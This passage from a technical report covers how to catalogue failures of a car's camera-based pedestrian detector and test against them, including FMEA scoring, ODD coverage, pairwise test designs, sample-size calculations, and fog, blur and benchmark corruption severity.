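| Wrong class | The label "traffic sign" on a pedestrian | The planner assumes that she will not move |
| Wrong position | A box that is too high, low or far to one side | The car misjudges her distance or path |
| Late detection | The first box appears at 20 m instead of 30 m | The car needs 26 m to stop and hits her |
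| Flickering detection | A box that comes and goes between frames | The car starts to brake, releases the brakes and starts again |

Standard scores can hide some of these errors. Suppose the car estimates distance from the point where a box meets the road. With the camera height and lens described above, the feet of a pedestrian 30 m away appear 1,000 × 1.3 / 30 ≈ 43 pixels below the horizon. If the lower edge of the box is 5 pixels too high, the estimate becomes 1,000 × 1.3 / 38.3 ≈ 34 m. The IoU is still about 0.9, so the box counts as correct, but the error of about 4 m is as large as the car's stopping reserve.

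Recall also doesn't distinguish flickering detections from people who are missed entirely. Suppose ten pedestrians are in view for ten frames and the detector finds 70 of the 100 appearances. It may miss the same three people in every frame, or miss each of the ten people in three frames. Recall is 0.70 either way, but in the first case the car never detects three of the people.

Late and flickering detection appear only in image sequences. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used the CV-HAZOP checklist to select image changes for tests and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries. They excluded all entries involving time, because a change to a single image cannot represent them. A catalogue made only for still images would also miss time-related failures.

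### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

An FMEA usually ends with a ranking. Analysts score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for its consequence (which FMEA manuals call "severity"), its occurrence and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores and deal with the highest products first. The scores below are invented:

| Failure mode | Consequence | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
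|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian in low sun | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Flickering box on a parked car | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

The parked car ranks first. But the scores are ordinal, so a 10 is worse than a 9 by an unknown amount. If the analysts had labelled the worst level 20 instead of 10, the missed pedestrian would score 200 and rank first, even though the order of the consequences and the analysts' opinion of both failures would be the same.

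A one-point error in a guess also matters more when the score is low. Raising an occurrence score from 2 to 3 increases the product by half, while raising it from 8 to 9 increases it by an eighth. The detection score is also ambiguous, because it could describe how likely a test is to find the problem before release or how likely the car is to detect it on the road.

Multiplying the factors makes sense when they are measured quantities. Suppose the car encounters 2,000 pedestrians in 1,000 hours, 5% of them in low sun. If it misses half of those at 30 m and gives no warning in 80% of the misses, it misses 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 pedestrians without a warning. Before testing, nobody knows the miss rate or how often the car would give a warning, but the makers can still sort the catalogue by consequence and then by exposure (how often the car encounters the condition).

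### A catalogue entry for low sun

The template below has nine fields. The example car's figures are again invented, except for the hours of low sun, which follow from the sun's path.

| Field | Low sun behind a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Condition | Sun 0–10° above the horizon, with its glare overlapping the pedestrian; visibility above 100 m |
| Sensor effect | Overexposure, blooming and lens reflections (CV-HAZOP entries 45–48); her outline loses contrast |
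| Model error | Missed pedestrian at 30 m; possibly late or flickering detection |
| Consequence | The car fails to brake in time from 50 km/h, and the driver faces the same glare |
| Exposure | At 50° north at the equinox, about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset, on roads that point towards the sun; number of pedestrians unknown |
| How it would be noticed | Share of saturated pixels around the lane; the sun's position, calculated from time, place and heading |
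| Test | Dummy at a known position 30 m ahead on a closed road, in a dark and a light coat, at several sun heights; the same scene under cloud for comparison. Pass: recall of at least 0.90 at the release threshold for every combination of coat and sun height |
| Owner | A named engineer in the camera team |
| Status | Open, not yet tested |

Filling in the fields exposes two weaknesses in the car's design. First, the supervising driver is supposed to catch the detector's mistakes, but the sun may dazzle both at once, so the makers cannot treat them as independent safeguards. Second, the car may not warn of the failure. The low-visibility alarm does not help, because visibility may be several kilometres despite the glare, and the detector's confidence scores may not reveal a missed pedestrian, who has no box and therefore no score.

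Each entry needs an owner so that someone is responsible for arranging the test. Its status should refer to a particular version of the model, and retraining the model reopens the entry.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a comparable form in medical imaging. It applies SHARD, a variant of HAZOP that follows data between software functions. The tables record at least the guide word, deviation, possible causes, effects, detection and protection, and a justification or design recommendation. The analysts broadened the guide word "value" from wrong data to wrong physical output, so that it covers excessive force by the robot as well as misinterpreted sensor data. A test catalogue also needs the exposure and a test, because it is used to decide what to test and how.

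### What analysts fail to imagine

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts can list only what they can imagine. The mammography analysis acknowledges that its effectiveness depends on how creatively people apply the guide words. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) reports that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field and that the number of combinations can explode. The 884 combinations in CV-HAZOP already form about 390,000 pairs.

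Machine learning makes the objection stronger. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. A pedestrian in a yellow coat is not such a deviation, so HAZOP could miss the failure in Koopman's example, where the deviation was in the training data. The makers can reduce this blind spot by treating the training set as another location and applying the guide words to it. The catalogue would then include entries such as "no construction zones" and "less rain", which someone could check by counting images.

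Comparing independent lists can also reveal failures that one of them misses. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) draws its camera noise factors from practical experience and expert consultation. Its list omits reflections that create ghost objects, while CV-HAZOP includes them. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, cover cameras, lidar and radar, and group faults by cause, including calibration, software and combinations of faults. They found that public datasets of adverse driving conditions concentrate on weather and neglect faults inside the sensors. Work on radar faults is comparatively scarce, and one of the hardware studies they cite models failing amplifiers and antenna elements in an airborne radar. Their toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded data,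 41 of them for cameras. Their examples show how the faults change the sensor data, but not how many errors a detector then makes.

The experiments on stereo vision tested whether listed hazards cause errors, not how many hazards the list had missed. Hu and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing completeness by taking 50 image changes from two software libraries, 45 of which they could trace to hazards in the checklist. This is weak evidence of good coverage, because the libraries contain mostly familiar effects that experts are likely to think of, such as blur, noise and frost. The other five changes may be harmless, rather than hazards the checklist missed.

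A stronger test would compare a catalogue written before release with the failures that occurred afterwards. The makers of the example car can collect the data themselves if they record whether each entry came from analysis, testing or the road. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) quotes a passage of ISO 21448 that includes lessons learnt among the sources of triggering conditions. If 10 of the first 40 distinct failure modes found in testing and on the road had no earlier entry, the analysts missed a quarter of those found so far. The true share may be higher, because testers tend to look for the failures listed in the catalogue.

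## Choosing the conditions, their combinations and the number of tests

The catalogue entry for low sun specifies tests with a dummy 30 m ahead, in each of two coats and at several sun heights. It doesn't specify how many sun heights to try, whether to repeat the test on a wet road, or how many pedestrians the detector must find before the makers can rely on the result. The answers depend on the purpose of the test. Testing a few varied conditions can reveal a failure, but to estimate how often it will happen in use, the makers need many independent tests and a record of how they chose them.

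### From the ODD to test conditions

The makers begin by turning the ODD into parameters they can measure or control, such as visibility in metres, the sun's height in degrees and the pedestrian's distance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two specifications for describing an ODD, ISO 34503 and BSI's PAS 1883, which can serve as a starting point. The failure catalogue adds parameters an ODD usually omits, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat.

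EASA expects developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but it does not prescribe a procedure. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues propose one in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). They first group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the grouping does not hide a difference that matters for safety. Next they work out which parameters depend on each other and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide each remaining parameter into ranges, with narrower ranges where a small change matters more. For the example car, the pedestrian's distance needs narrow ranges around 26 m, the car's stopping distance.

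They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five parameters, divided into ranges, gave 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice left 192,000. They then removed cases in which the two aircraft could not come within 100 feet of each other vertically or were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416. For example, the aircraft can change height by at most about 53 feet per second, so with 10 seconds to go it cannot come within 100 feet of another that is more than about 630 feet above or below it. An existing collection of 1.97 million data points covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6%, because nobody had designed it for coverage.

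Removing combinations that seem harmless can hide failures that the system itself causes. Two aircraft moving apart, for example, stay safe only if the system does not advise one to turn back towards the other. For the example car, the equivalent mistake would be to leave out empty roads, which would remove every test in which the car might brake for a reflection.

Once the ranges are set, the makers test just inside, at and just outside each limit. For the ODD's visibility limit of 100 m, they could test at 110, 100 and 90 m if their instruments measure visibility to within a few metres. The requirements for normal driving apply at 110 and 100 m, and those for the reduced mode apply at 90 m. An error in the car's visibility reading may make it slow down too early, at 110 m, so the testers should record recall and speed separately. They repeat the three tests around 75 m, where the car has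 to withdraw.

In ordinary software, errors cluster at the limits of a range because programmers sometimes get comparisons such as "less than 100" wrong. The software that switches the car between modes contains such comparisons, but the detector does not, and its performance may drop well inside a range that the engineers treated as uniform.

### Ranges that look alike only to an engineer

Dividing a parameter into ranges saves work only if one test can stand in for others in the same range. "Night" includes both a lit high street and an unlit lane, and the training set may contain thousands of images of one and almost none of the other. Stefani and colleagues point out that a neural network can map inputs that are close together in the ODD to distant internal representations, and inputs with different meanings to similar ones.

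Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes that testers keep splitting a class of situations until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. He concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources. But testers can check for the more obvious differences in failure rate within a class by splitting it according to a property they did not use to define it.

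Suppose the detector misses 20 of 200 pedestrians at dusk, each filmed on a separate occasion. The testers sort the images by whether the street lamps were on, and find 4 misses among 100 pedestrians under lit lamps and 16 among 100 without them. If the lamps made no difference, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.042.

The observed difference of 0.12 is 2.8 times as large, which would happen by chance about once in 200 such comparisons. "Dusk" should therefore become two ranges. The testers should still confirm the split on new images, because on average about one in 20 irrelevant properties will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

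### Nine tests for 81 combinations

Suppose the makers want to vary four factors, each at three levels: visibility (clear, 200 m or 100 m), light (day, dusk or night), the pedestrian's distance (10, 20 or 30 m) and the contrast between her clothes and the background (high, medium or low). There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A pairwise design selects a few of them so that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. For these four factors, nine tests are enough:

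| Test | Visibility | Light | Distance | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | 10 m | High |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | 20 m | Medium |
| 3 | Clear | Night | 30 m | Low |
| 4 | 200 m | Day | 20 m | Low |
| 5 | 200 m | Dusk | 30 m | High |
| 6 | 200 m | Night | 10 m | Medium |
| 7 | 100 m | Day | 30 m | Medium |
| 8 | 100 m | Dusk | 10 m | Low |
| 9 | 100 m | Night | 20 m | High |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, for a total of 54. Each test covers six of these combinations, one for each pair of factors, so nine tests cover all 54 exactly once. Fewer tests would miss some combinations, because visibility and light alone have nine.

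No test in the table combines 100 m visibility, night and a pedestrian at 30 m. Test 9 has 100 m visibility at night, test 7 has 100 m visibility with a pedestrian at 30 m, and test 3 has a pedestrian at 30 m at night. A detector that fails only when all three conditions coincide would therefore pass all nine tests. The design covers 36 of the 108 three-way combinations, and covering all of them needs 27 tests.

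The makers can also add individual tests by hand. The obvious one to add is the combination of 100 m, night, 30 m and low contrast, which has the hardest level of every factor and is missing from the table.

If only test 7 fails, the makers know that some combination of 100 m, day, 30 m and medium contrast causes the failure, but it could be any of the six pairs, or three or all four factors together. They then have to change one factor at a time to find out which. They also need many images for each test, because a detector with a recall of only 0.50 in the conditions of test 7 would still find the pedestrian in a single image half the time.

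The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, models a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car at a junction. The model has ten factors, including the sky, the state of the road and the pedestrian's pose, which give 11,520 combinations. Requiring a wet or icy road to have reflections reduces these to 9,216. PICT, a free program, covered every pair of factor values in 21 tests and every three-way combination in 73.

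Existing tests can count towards pair coverage. The Bosch researchers had eight scenarios that covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs, and PICT added 15 tests to cover the rest. Sets of 21 randomly chosen tests missed about 28 pairs on average. Sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually missed none. These figures measure which combinations of conditions appear in the tests, not how many detector errors either method would find.

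### Whether failures involve only a few factors

The case for pairwise testing comes from experience with ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real programs in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. This supports testing up to four factors together rather than stopping at two. There is less reason to expect the same pattern in a neural network, because every pixel can influence its output, while each branch in a conventional program usually depends on only a few variables.

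In an early experiment, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images (*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*). They kept only image changes, such as extra brightness or a slight rotation, that left the predicted angle within a set tolerance when applied alone, and combined them in a pairwise design. For one original image, 29 of the 121 combined tests pushed one model outside its tolerance, and 95 did so for another model. Changes that are harmless alone can therefore cause errors together. But each test in a pairwise design sets every factor, so the counts do not show that two changes were enough to cause an error.

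In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model on the results of tests with one or two changes, then used it to predict accuracy under three or four. The five tasks included a detector on 1,000 images of city driving, with changes in position, scale, contrast and brightness. Averaged over groups of tests, the predictions were generally within 7 percentage points of the measured accuracy. In the hardest group, where all three changes were at severity 3 or higher out of 5, the largest error on any task was about 11 points. An error of that size matters for the example car, because a predicted recall of 0.90 might really be 0.79.

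The method also leads to a simple check for interactions. Suppose that, of the pedestrians the detector finds in clear daylight, it still finds 94% in fog and 90% at night. If the two effects were independent, it would find 0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 85% in fog at night. If it finds only 70%, fog and darkness make each other worse, and the makers should test that pair with every level of the other factors. Arif and colleagues warn that their predictions can be wrong if an effect appears only when three or more changes coincide, and they recommend a few three-way tests where testers suspect this.

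The strongest evidence against relying on pairs comes from models that answer questions about images. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) altered 1,500 photographs and questions, for example by blurring the image and adding typing errors to the question. It tested each change separately, then all 400 combinations of one image change and one text change. On questions that had passed every separate test, two models from the Qwen family failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, but 26–29% of those questions failed under at least one combination.

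Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. Pairwise designs found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, compared with 43–44% for random choice and 65–68% for starting with the strongest changes. However, 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at some weaker one, partly because the stronger text changes could alter different letters instead of just adding to the weaker changes. The same can happen in street images, for instance if light rain puts a drop in front of a pedestrian and heavy rain does not.

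These results are compatible with those of Arif and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Arif and colleagues predicted average accuracy, while Wan and Wang asked whether each input was safe. A few factors may explain most of the fall in average recall without predicting which pedestrian the detector will miss. The 2021 steering study is too small to settle the question for driving, and neither of the 2026 studies used real weather. For the example car, a pairwise design is a sensible minimum. The makers should add the hardest combinations, three-way tests of factors that interact, and some random tests to cover combinations that nobody thought important.

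### What condition coverage measures

Condition coverage is the share of the required conditions or combinations that appear in a test set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it, for any chosen number of factors t, as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that are present. A coverage figure means little unless t is stated, because the same test set can have very different coverage at different values of t. The nine-row table covers 100% of single levels and of pairs, but 36/108 = 33% of three-way combinations and 9/81 = 11% of complete combinations.

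*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure that compares two sets of data by counting the combinations present in one and missing from the other. Developers could use it to compare road recordings with their test set. If the recordings contain pedestrians with low contrast in rain at dusk and the test set does not, the comparison lists that combination as missing, even if nobody had included it in the requirements. It can find the gap only if the recordings have labels for rain, light and contrast.

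A test set can reach 100% coverage while the detector fails every test, because Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single scenario falls within it, whatever the outcome. They call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient. In an earlier report that they review, EASA and the aerospace company Collins ask instead for a sufficient number of examples in each part of the ODD, but do not specify how finely to divide it. If each factor is divided into wide enough ranges, almost any test set has full coverage. Coverage also does not account for factors missing from the model, such as yellow clothing.

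Some researchers have tried to measure test coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage is the proportion of a network's neurons that the tests activate, and the pairwise images in the steering study increased it considerably. But Wan and Wang cite later work in which tests with higher neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects. *CIT4DNN* combines values of an image-generating model's hidden variables instead of named conditions. This can produce varied and rare images without a list of factors, but a hidden variable may not correspond to anything an engineer could put in a requirement.

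### Exposure, consequence and expected weakness

Even a small ODD has more combinations of conditions than the makers can test thoroughly, so they need a rule for which to prioritize. They can choose tests by how often the car meets a condition, how much harm an error would cause there, or how likely the detector is to fail.

| Basis of selection | Tests for the example car | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
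| Exposure | Pedestrians in the proportions in which the cars meet them | Estimating the failure rate in use |
| Consequence | Extra tests of pedestrians in the car's path just beyond its stopping distance | Tighter limits on the errors that do most harm |
| Expected weakness | Low sun, unlit lanes and conditions in which an earlier version failed | Finding failures quickly |

Selecting conditions by exposure gives few tests of rare ones. If 5% of pedestrians appear in low sun, a random sample of 1,000 includes about 50 of them, and perhaps a handful in dark coats with the glare directly behind them. Selecting by consequence adds tests of those conditions where an error would be serious. A pedestrian 27 m ahead leaves the car about 1 m of reserve, so detecting that pedestrian late is worse than detecting one on the far pavement late, regardless of how common each case is.

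Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that a test set covering every real situation would be impossibly large. They propose concentrating on critical inputs, an approach inspired by software tests that target known types of defect. Conditions that are scarce in a detector's training set are an obvious place to look for such inputs.

Earlier test results can also guide the choice of combinations. Wan and Wang ranked their 400 combinations by how often three other models had failed on them. Testing the first 25 on each question found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for each Qwen model. Testing only the first ten found about 70%, compared with about 30% for ten tests that started with the strongest changes. The ranking saves effort only if the earlier results already exist, because collecting them took more than 300,000 queries.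 A ranking based on old models may also miss a weakness that first appears in a new model.

Testers should label each test with the rule used to select it. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether 100 misses in 1,000 tests mean that the detector is poor or that the testers chose difficult images.

### From a hard test set to a failure rate in use

Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers gets 86%. If the supplier has promised 90%, the first tester accepts the product and the second rejects it. A test set with Germany's ratio of cats to dogs, about four to three, would give 90.7%.

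The same calculation applies to the example car. Suppose its makers test 1,000 pedestrians at 30 m and deliberately include many in difficult conditions:

| Condition | Tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share of pedestrians in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other permitted conditions | 400 | 8 | 2% | 93% |
| Fog, visibility 100–200 m | 300 | 30 | 10% | 2% |
| Low sun | 300 | 90 | 30% | 5% |

The detector missed 128 of the 1,000, or 12.8%. To estimate the miss rate in use, the makers weight each rate by its share on the road:

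0.93 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.036.

So the expected miss rate is 3.6%, less than a third of the raw figure. The detector still fails the requirement in low sun, where it misses 30% and the limit is 10%. Wiesbrock similarly describes a system that meets its required average while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, and argues that the requirement has to hold for each group separately.

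The weighted estimate depends on the accuracy of the shares. If 10% of pedestrians appear in low sun instead of 5%, and correspondingly fewer appear in ordinary conditions, the estimate rises to 5.0%. Weighting also cannot supply a rate for an untested condition. It corrects for the number of tests in each condition, but not for how the testers chose the images. If they filled the low-sun group with images in which an earlier version had missed pedestrians, 30% is not the rate for low sun in general. Each group therefore needs some randomly selected images, and only these should be used in the calculation.

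Wiesbrock argues that results from combinatorial designs are not valid without information about how often each condition occurs. This is true if the results are used to claim a failure rate. But Gladisch and colleagues state that they care about each individual test rather than an aggregate. The objection does not apply to their purpose, because missing a child in a pairwise test is a real failure however rare the combination of conditions.

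*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) tries to use one dataset both to reflect the distribution of conditions in the operational design domain and to cover every required combination of them. It checks the distribution first, because adding data to correct the proportions would change the mix of combinations. However, adding rare combinations afterwards also disturbs the proportions. It is simpler to keep a random sample for estimating rates and a separate set for covering combinations.

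### How many tests are enough

Suppose the detector's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the makers need enough tests that a detector exactly at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With 95% confidence, 299 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure limit the rate to about 3/n. Wiesbrock's example of a train that has to detect people on the track with 99.9999% sensitivity would therefore need about three million tests without a miss. Each limit applies only to the conditions sampled, so 299 passes in daylight don't limit the failure rate at night.

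The makers have to fix the number of tests in advance. If they allow for one failure from the start, they need 473 tests to reach the same limit of 1%. Suppose they instead plan 299 tests, see one failure, and extend the series to 473, accepting the detector if no more failures occur. A detector with a failure rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Replacing a failed test with a new one is worse, because the failure then disappears from the record.

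For a required recall of 0.90, only 29 tests without a miss are necessary. But a detector with a true recall of 0.92, which meets the requirement, would find all 29 pedestrians only about 9% of the time. A larger test that tolerates some misses is fairer to good detectors. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for its size:

n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²,

where p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate that the makers expect. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often they are willing to reject a good detector or accept a bad one, and both are 1.645 if each error may occur 5% of the time. With p₀ = 0.10 and p = 0.05, the formula gives 291 tests. That is 2,619 for the nine rows of the pairwise table if each row has to meet the requirement separately, and 23,571 for all 81 combinations.

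### Frames from the same clip

All these numbers assume independent tests, but frames from the same video are far from independent. If glare hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably still hide her in the next, a fraction of a second later. The within-clip correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 when the frames behave like separate tests and 1 when every frame in a clip has the same result. With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5, a miss in one frame raises the probability of a miss in another frame of the same clip from 1% to about 50%.

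To see what this does to the sample size, score each frame 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of one score. For m independent frames, the variance of the total is mσ². Correlation adds a term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of frames:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets, the design effect, is the number of correlated frames equivalent to one independent frame. For 30 clips of 10 frames with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 frames count as 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 tests. If none of them contains a miss, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5.3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

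Longer clips hardly help. With 100 frames from each of the 30 clips and the same correlation, the 3,000 frames would count as about 59 tests. One frame from each of 300 separate clips would count as 300.

The figure of 55 is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. A harder problem is that the makers cannot estimate the correlation between failures from a test that had none. They can take it from an earlier version that failed, or assume the worst case and count each clip as a single test. Thirty clips without a miss then give a limit of 9.5%, which holds whatever the correlation within clips, provided that the clips are independent of each other.

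If the detector sometimes fails, testers can avoid choosing a value for the correlation by resampling whole groups. Wan and Wang's 1,500 questions came from only 1,065 groups of images. To calculate their margins of error, they repeatedly drew groups at random, kept all the questions and altered versions in a group together, and observed how much the results varied. For the example car, a group would be a clip, or all the clips from one street on one day. The method does not work when there are no failures, because every resample also has none. The same grouping applies to artificial variations, so 400 altered versions of one photograph belong to one group and do not count as 400 independent tests.

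The low-sun entry in the catalogue has two coats and four sun heights, which make eight combinations. At 291 tests per combination, that is 2,328 tests. If each test takes three minutes, they will take about 116 hours of low sun, or 58 cloudless days with two usable hours a day. Even then, every test would use the same dummy on the same road.

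## Setting how severe each condition is and producing the test images

The system's makers could add glare or fog to existing photographs digitally, which is faster than waiting for low sun on a test road and gives more varied images. But they then have to decide how strong each effect should be, check that the correct answer for each image hasn't changed, and find out whether the results also hold on the road.

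Severity is how strongly a condition degrades the input. Testers can express it in physical units, as a measured change in the image, or by what people can still recognise.

### Fog in metres of visibility

Fog droplets scatter a constant fraction of the light in every metre of air. The difference in brightness between a pedestrian and a wall just behind her therefore shrinks exponentially with distance. At a distance d, the share of the contrast that remains is

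exp(−βd),

where β describes how dense the fog is. Visibility, V, is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Since exp(−3.0) ≈ 0.05, β is about 3.0 / V. For a pedestrian 30 m ahead of the example car, this gives:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast remaining at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.015 | 64% |
| 100 m (ODD limit) | 0.030 | 41% |
| 75 m (car withdraws) | 0.040 | 30% |
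| 50 m | 0.060 | 17% |

Testers should space fog levels more closely where visibility is low, because the same drop in metres increases difficulty more there. Reducing visibility from 200 to 150 m lowers contrast by 9 percentage points, while reducing it from 100 to 50 m lowers it by 24.

The same formula tells software how to add fog to a clear photograph. If t is the remaining share of contrast, then

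new brightness = t × original brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog.

Suppose the coat has a brightness of 50, the wall 150 and the fog 200, on a scale proportional to the amount of light. At 100 m visibility, the coat becomes 139 and the wall 180, so the difference falls from 100 to 41. At 50 m, they become 175 and 192, and the difference falls to 17. The contrast also depends on what is behind her. If there is no wall and the road behind her vanishes into the fog, the coat at 100 m visibility differs from its background by 61 instead of 41.

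To apply the formula, the software needs the distance from the camera to the object shown in each pixel, which a laser scanner can measure, for example. It must also convert the pixel values beforehand, because ordinary photographs don't store values proportional to the amount of light. The formula doesn't cover a car's own headlights, which light up the fog in front of the camera at night.

Other conditions, such as motion blur, have physical units too. The example car's lens spreads one radian over about 1,000 pixels near the centre of the image. If the car turns at 20° (0.35 radians) per second and the exposure lasts 0.02 s, the picture smears by 1,000 × 0.35 × 0.02 ≈ 7 pixels, which is about a third of a pedestrian's width at 30 m but only a seventeenth at 5 m. In *CrowdCC*, which tested models that count people in crowds, Hasan and Peng (2026) allowed for this kind of difference by scaling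 motion blur to the typical spacing between neighbouring heads in each image.

Makers can define an ODD's conditions in physical units and check them with instruments on the road. But mud on a lens has no convenient unit, and metres of visibility cannot be compared with degrees of sun height.

### Measuring the change in the image

To put different conditions on one scale, testers can compare the altered image with the original. The simplest common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

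PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change in pixel value. A higher PSNR means less change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart its internal representations are.

A measure for the whole image can be badly misleading about one pedestrian. Brightening every pixel by 16 steps gives a PSNR of about 24 dB but hardly affects how well she can be seen. Erasing her by changing the 1,140 pixels she occupies by 100 steps each gives an MSE of only 5.5, because the frame has two million pixels, and a PSNR of about 41 dB. By this measure, erasing her is a much smaller change than brightening the image. The makers should therefore also calculate the change inside her bounding box and a margin around it.

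Most robustness tests have used neither physical units nor measured change. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels, to a standard collection of photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
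- Digital effects: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Researchers usually combine the results into a single score, the mean corruption error. The benchmark's designers chose the settings for the five severity levels, such as the width of a blur, separately for each corruption, so level 3 fog is not necessarily as strong as level 3 noise.

Later researchers applied the idea to object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that several different datasets are now called COCO-C. One contains every image with every corruption at every level. Another gives each image a single corruption at a single level, and a third uses faults in real cameras instead. A score on COCO-C is therefore meaningless unless the tester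 states which version it refers to.

### Where a degradation starts and what it looks like

Becker and colleagues classify each degradation by its main cause and its main visible effect. The cause is one of four stages on the way to the model:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, snow, something in front of the lens |
| Sensor and optics | Noise, defocus, a damaged sensor |
| Image processing and compression | Wrong white balance, JPEG artefacts |
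| Transfer and system | Memory errors, a faulty cable |

They distinguish 11 visible effects: noise, blur, weather, compression, colour, exposure, geometry, resolution, obstruction, texture and contrast, and changes over time.

Both labels are useful because similar-looking images can have different causes. Defocus depends on an object's distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the picture. A detector that works on uniformly smoothed images may still fail on images with motion blur. The stages also suggest an order for combining effects. Fog affects light before the sensor adds noise, so software should add fog first. Otherwise, the simulated fog would fade the noise as well as the pedestrian.

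Becker and colleagues built COCO-Degradation to test detectors, using 59 existing operators, programs that each apply one degradation. Of these, 19 follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 imitate camera and system faults. Each operator has five levels. Applying them all to 5,000 COCO images produces nearly 1.5 million altered images, but these come from only 5,000 independent scenes. The researchers measured the strength of each level with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

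### Why level 3 is not always level 3

Two of the operators have the same name, "Gaussian blur". One follows ImageNet-C, and the other belongs to a set used by ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality. Their average LPIPS scores, where a higher number means more change, are:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C blur | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| ARNIQA blur | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |

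At level 3, the ImageNet-C version scores two and a half times as high as the ARNIQA version. ImageNet-C's level 1 is the closest match for ARNIQA's level 3. Two suppliers testing the same detector at "blur level 3" could therefore correctly report different results, a pass with the ARNIQA version and a fail with the ImageNet-C version.

The severity levels within one operator are also unevenly spaced. The LPIPS of ImageNet-C's blur rises by 0.145 between levels 1 and 2, but by only 0.060 between levels 3 and 4. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, gets weaker from level 2 to level 3, with its LPIPS falling from 0.511 to 0.207. A detector might therefore seem to recover at level 3 only because the test has become easier.

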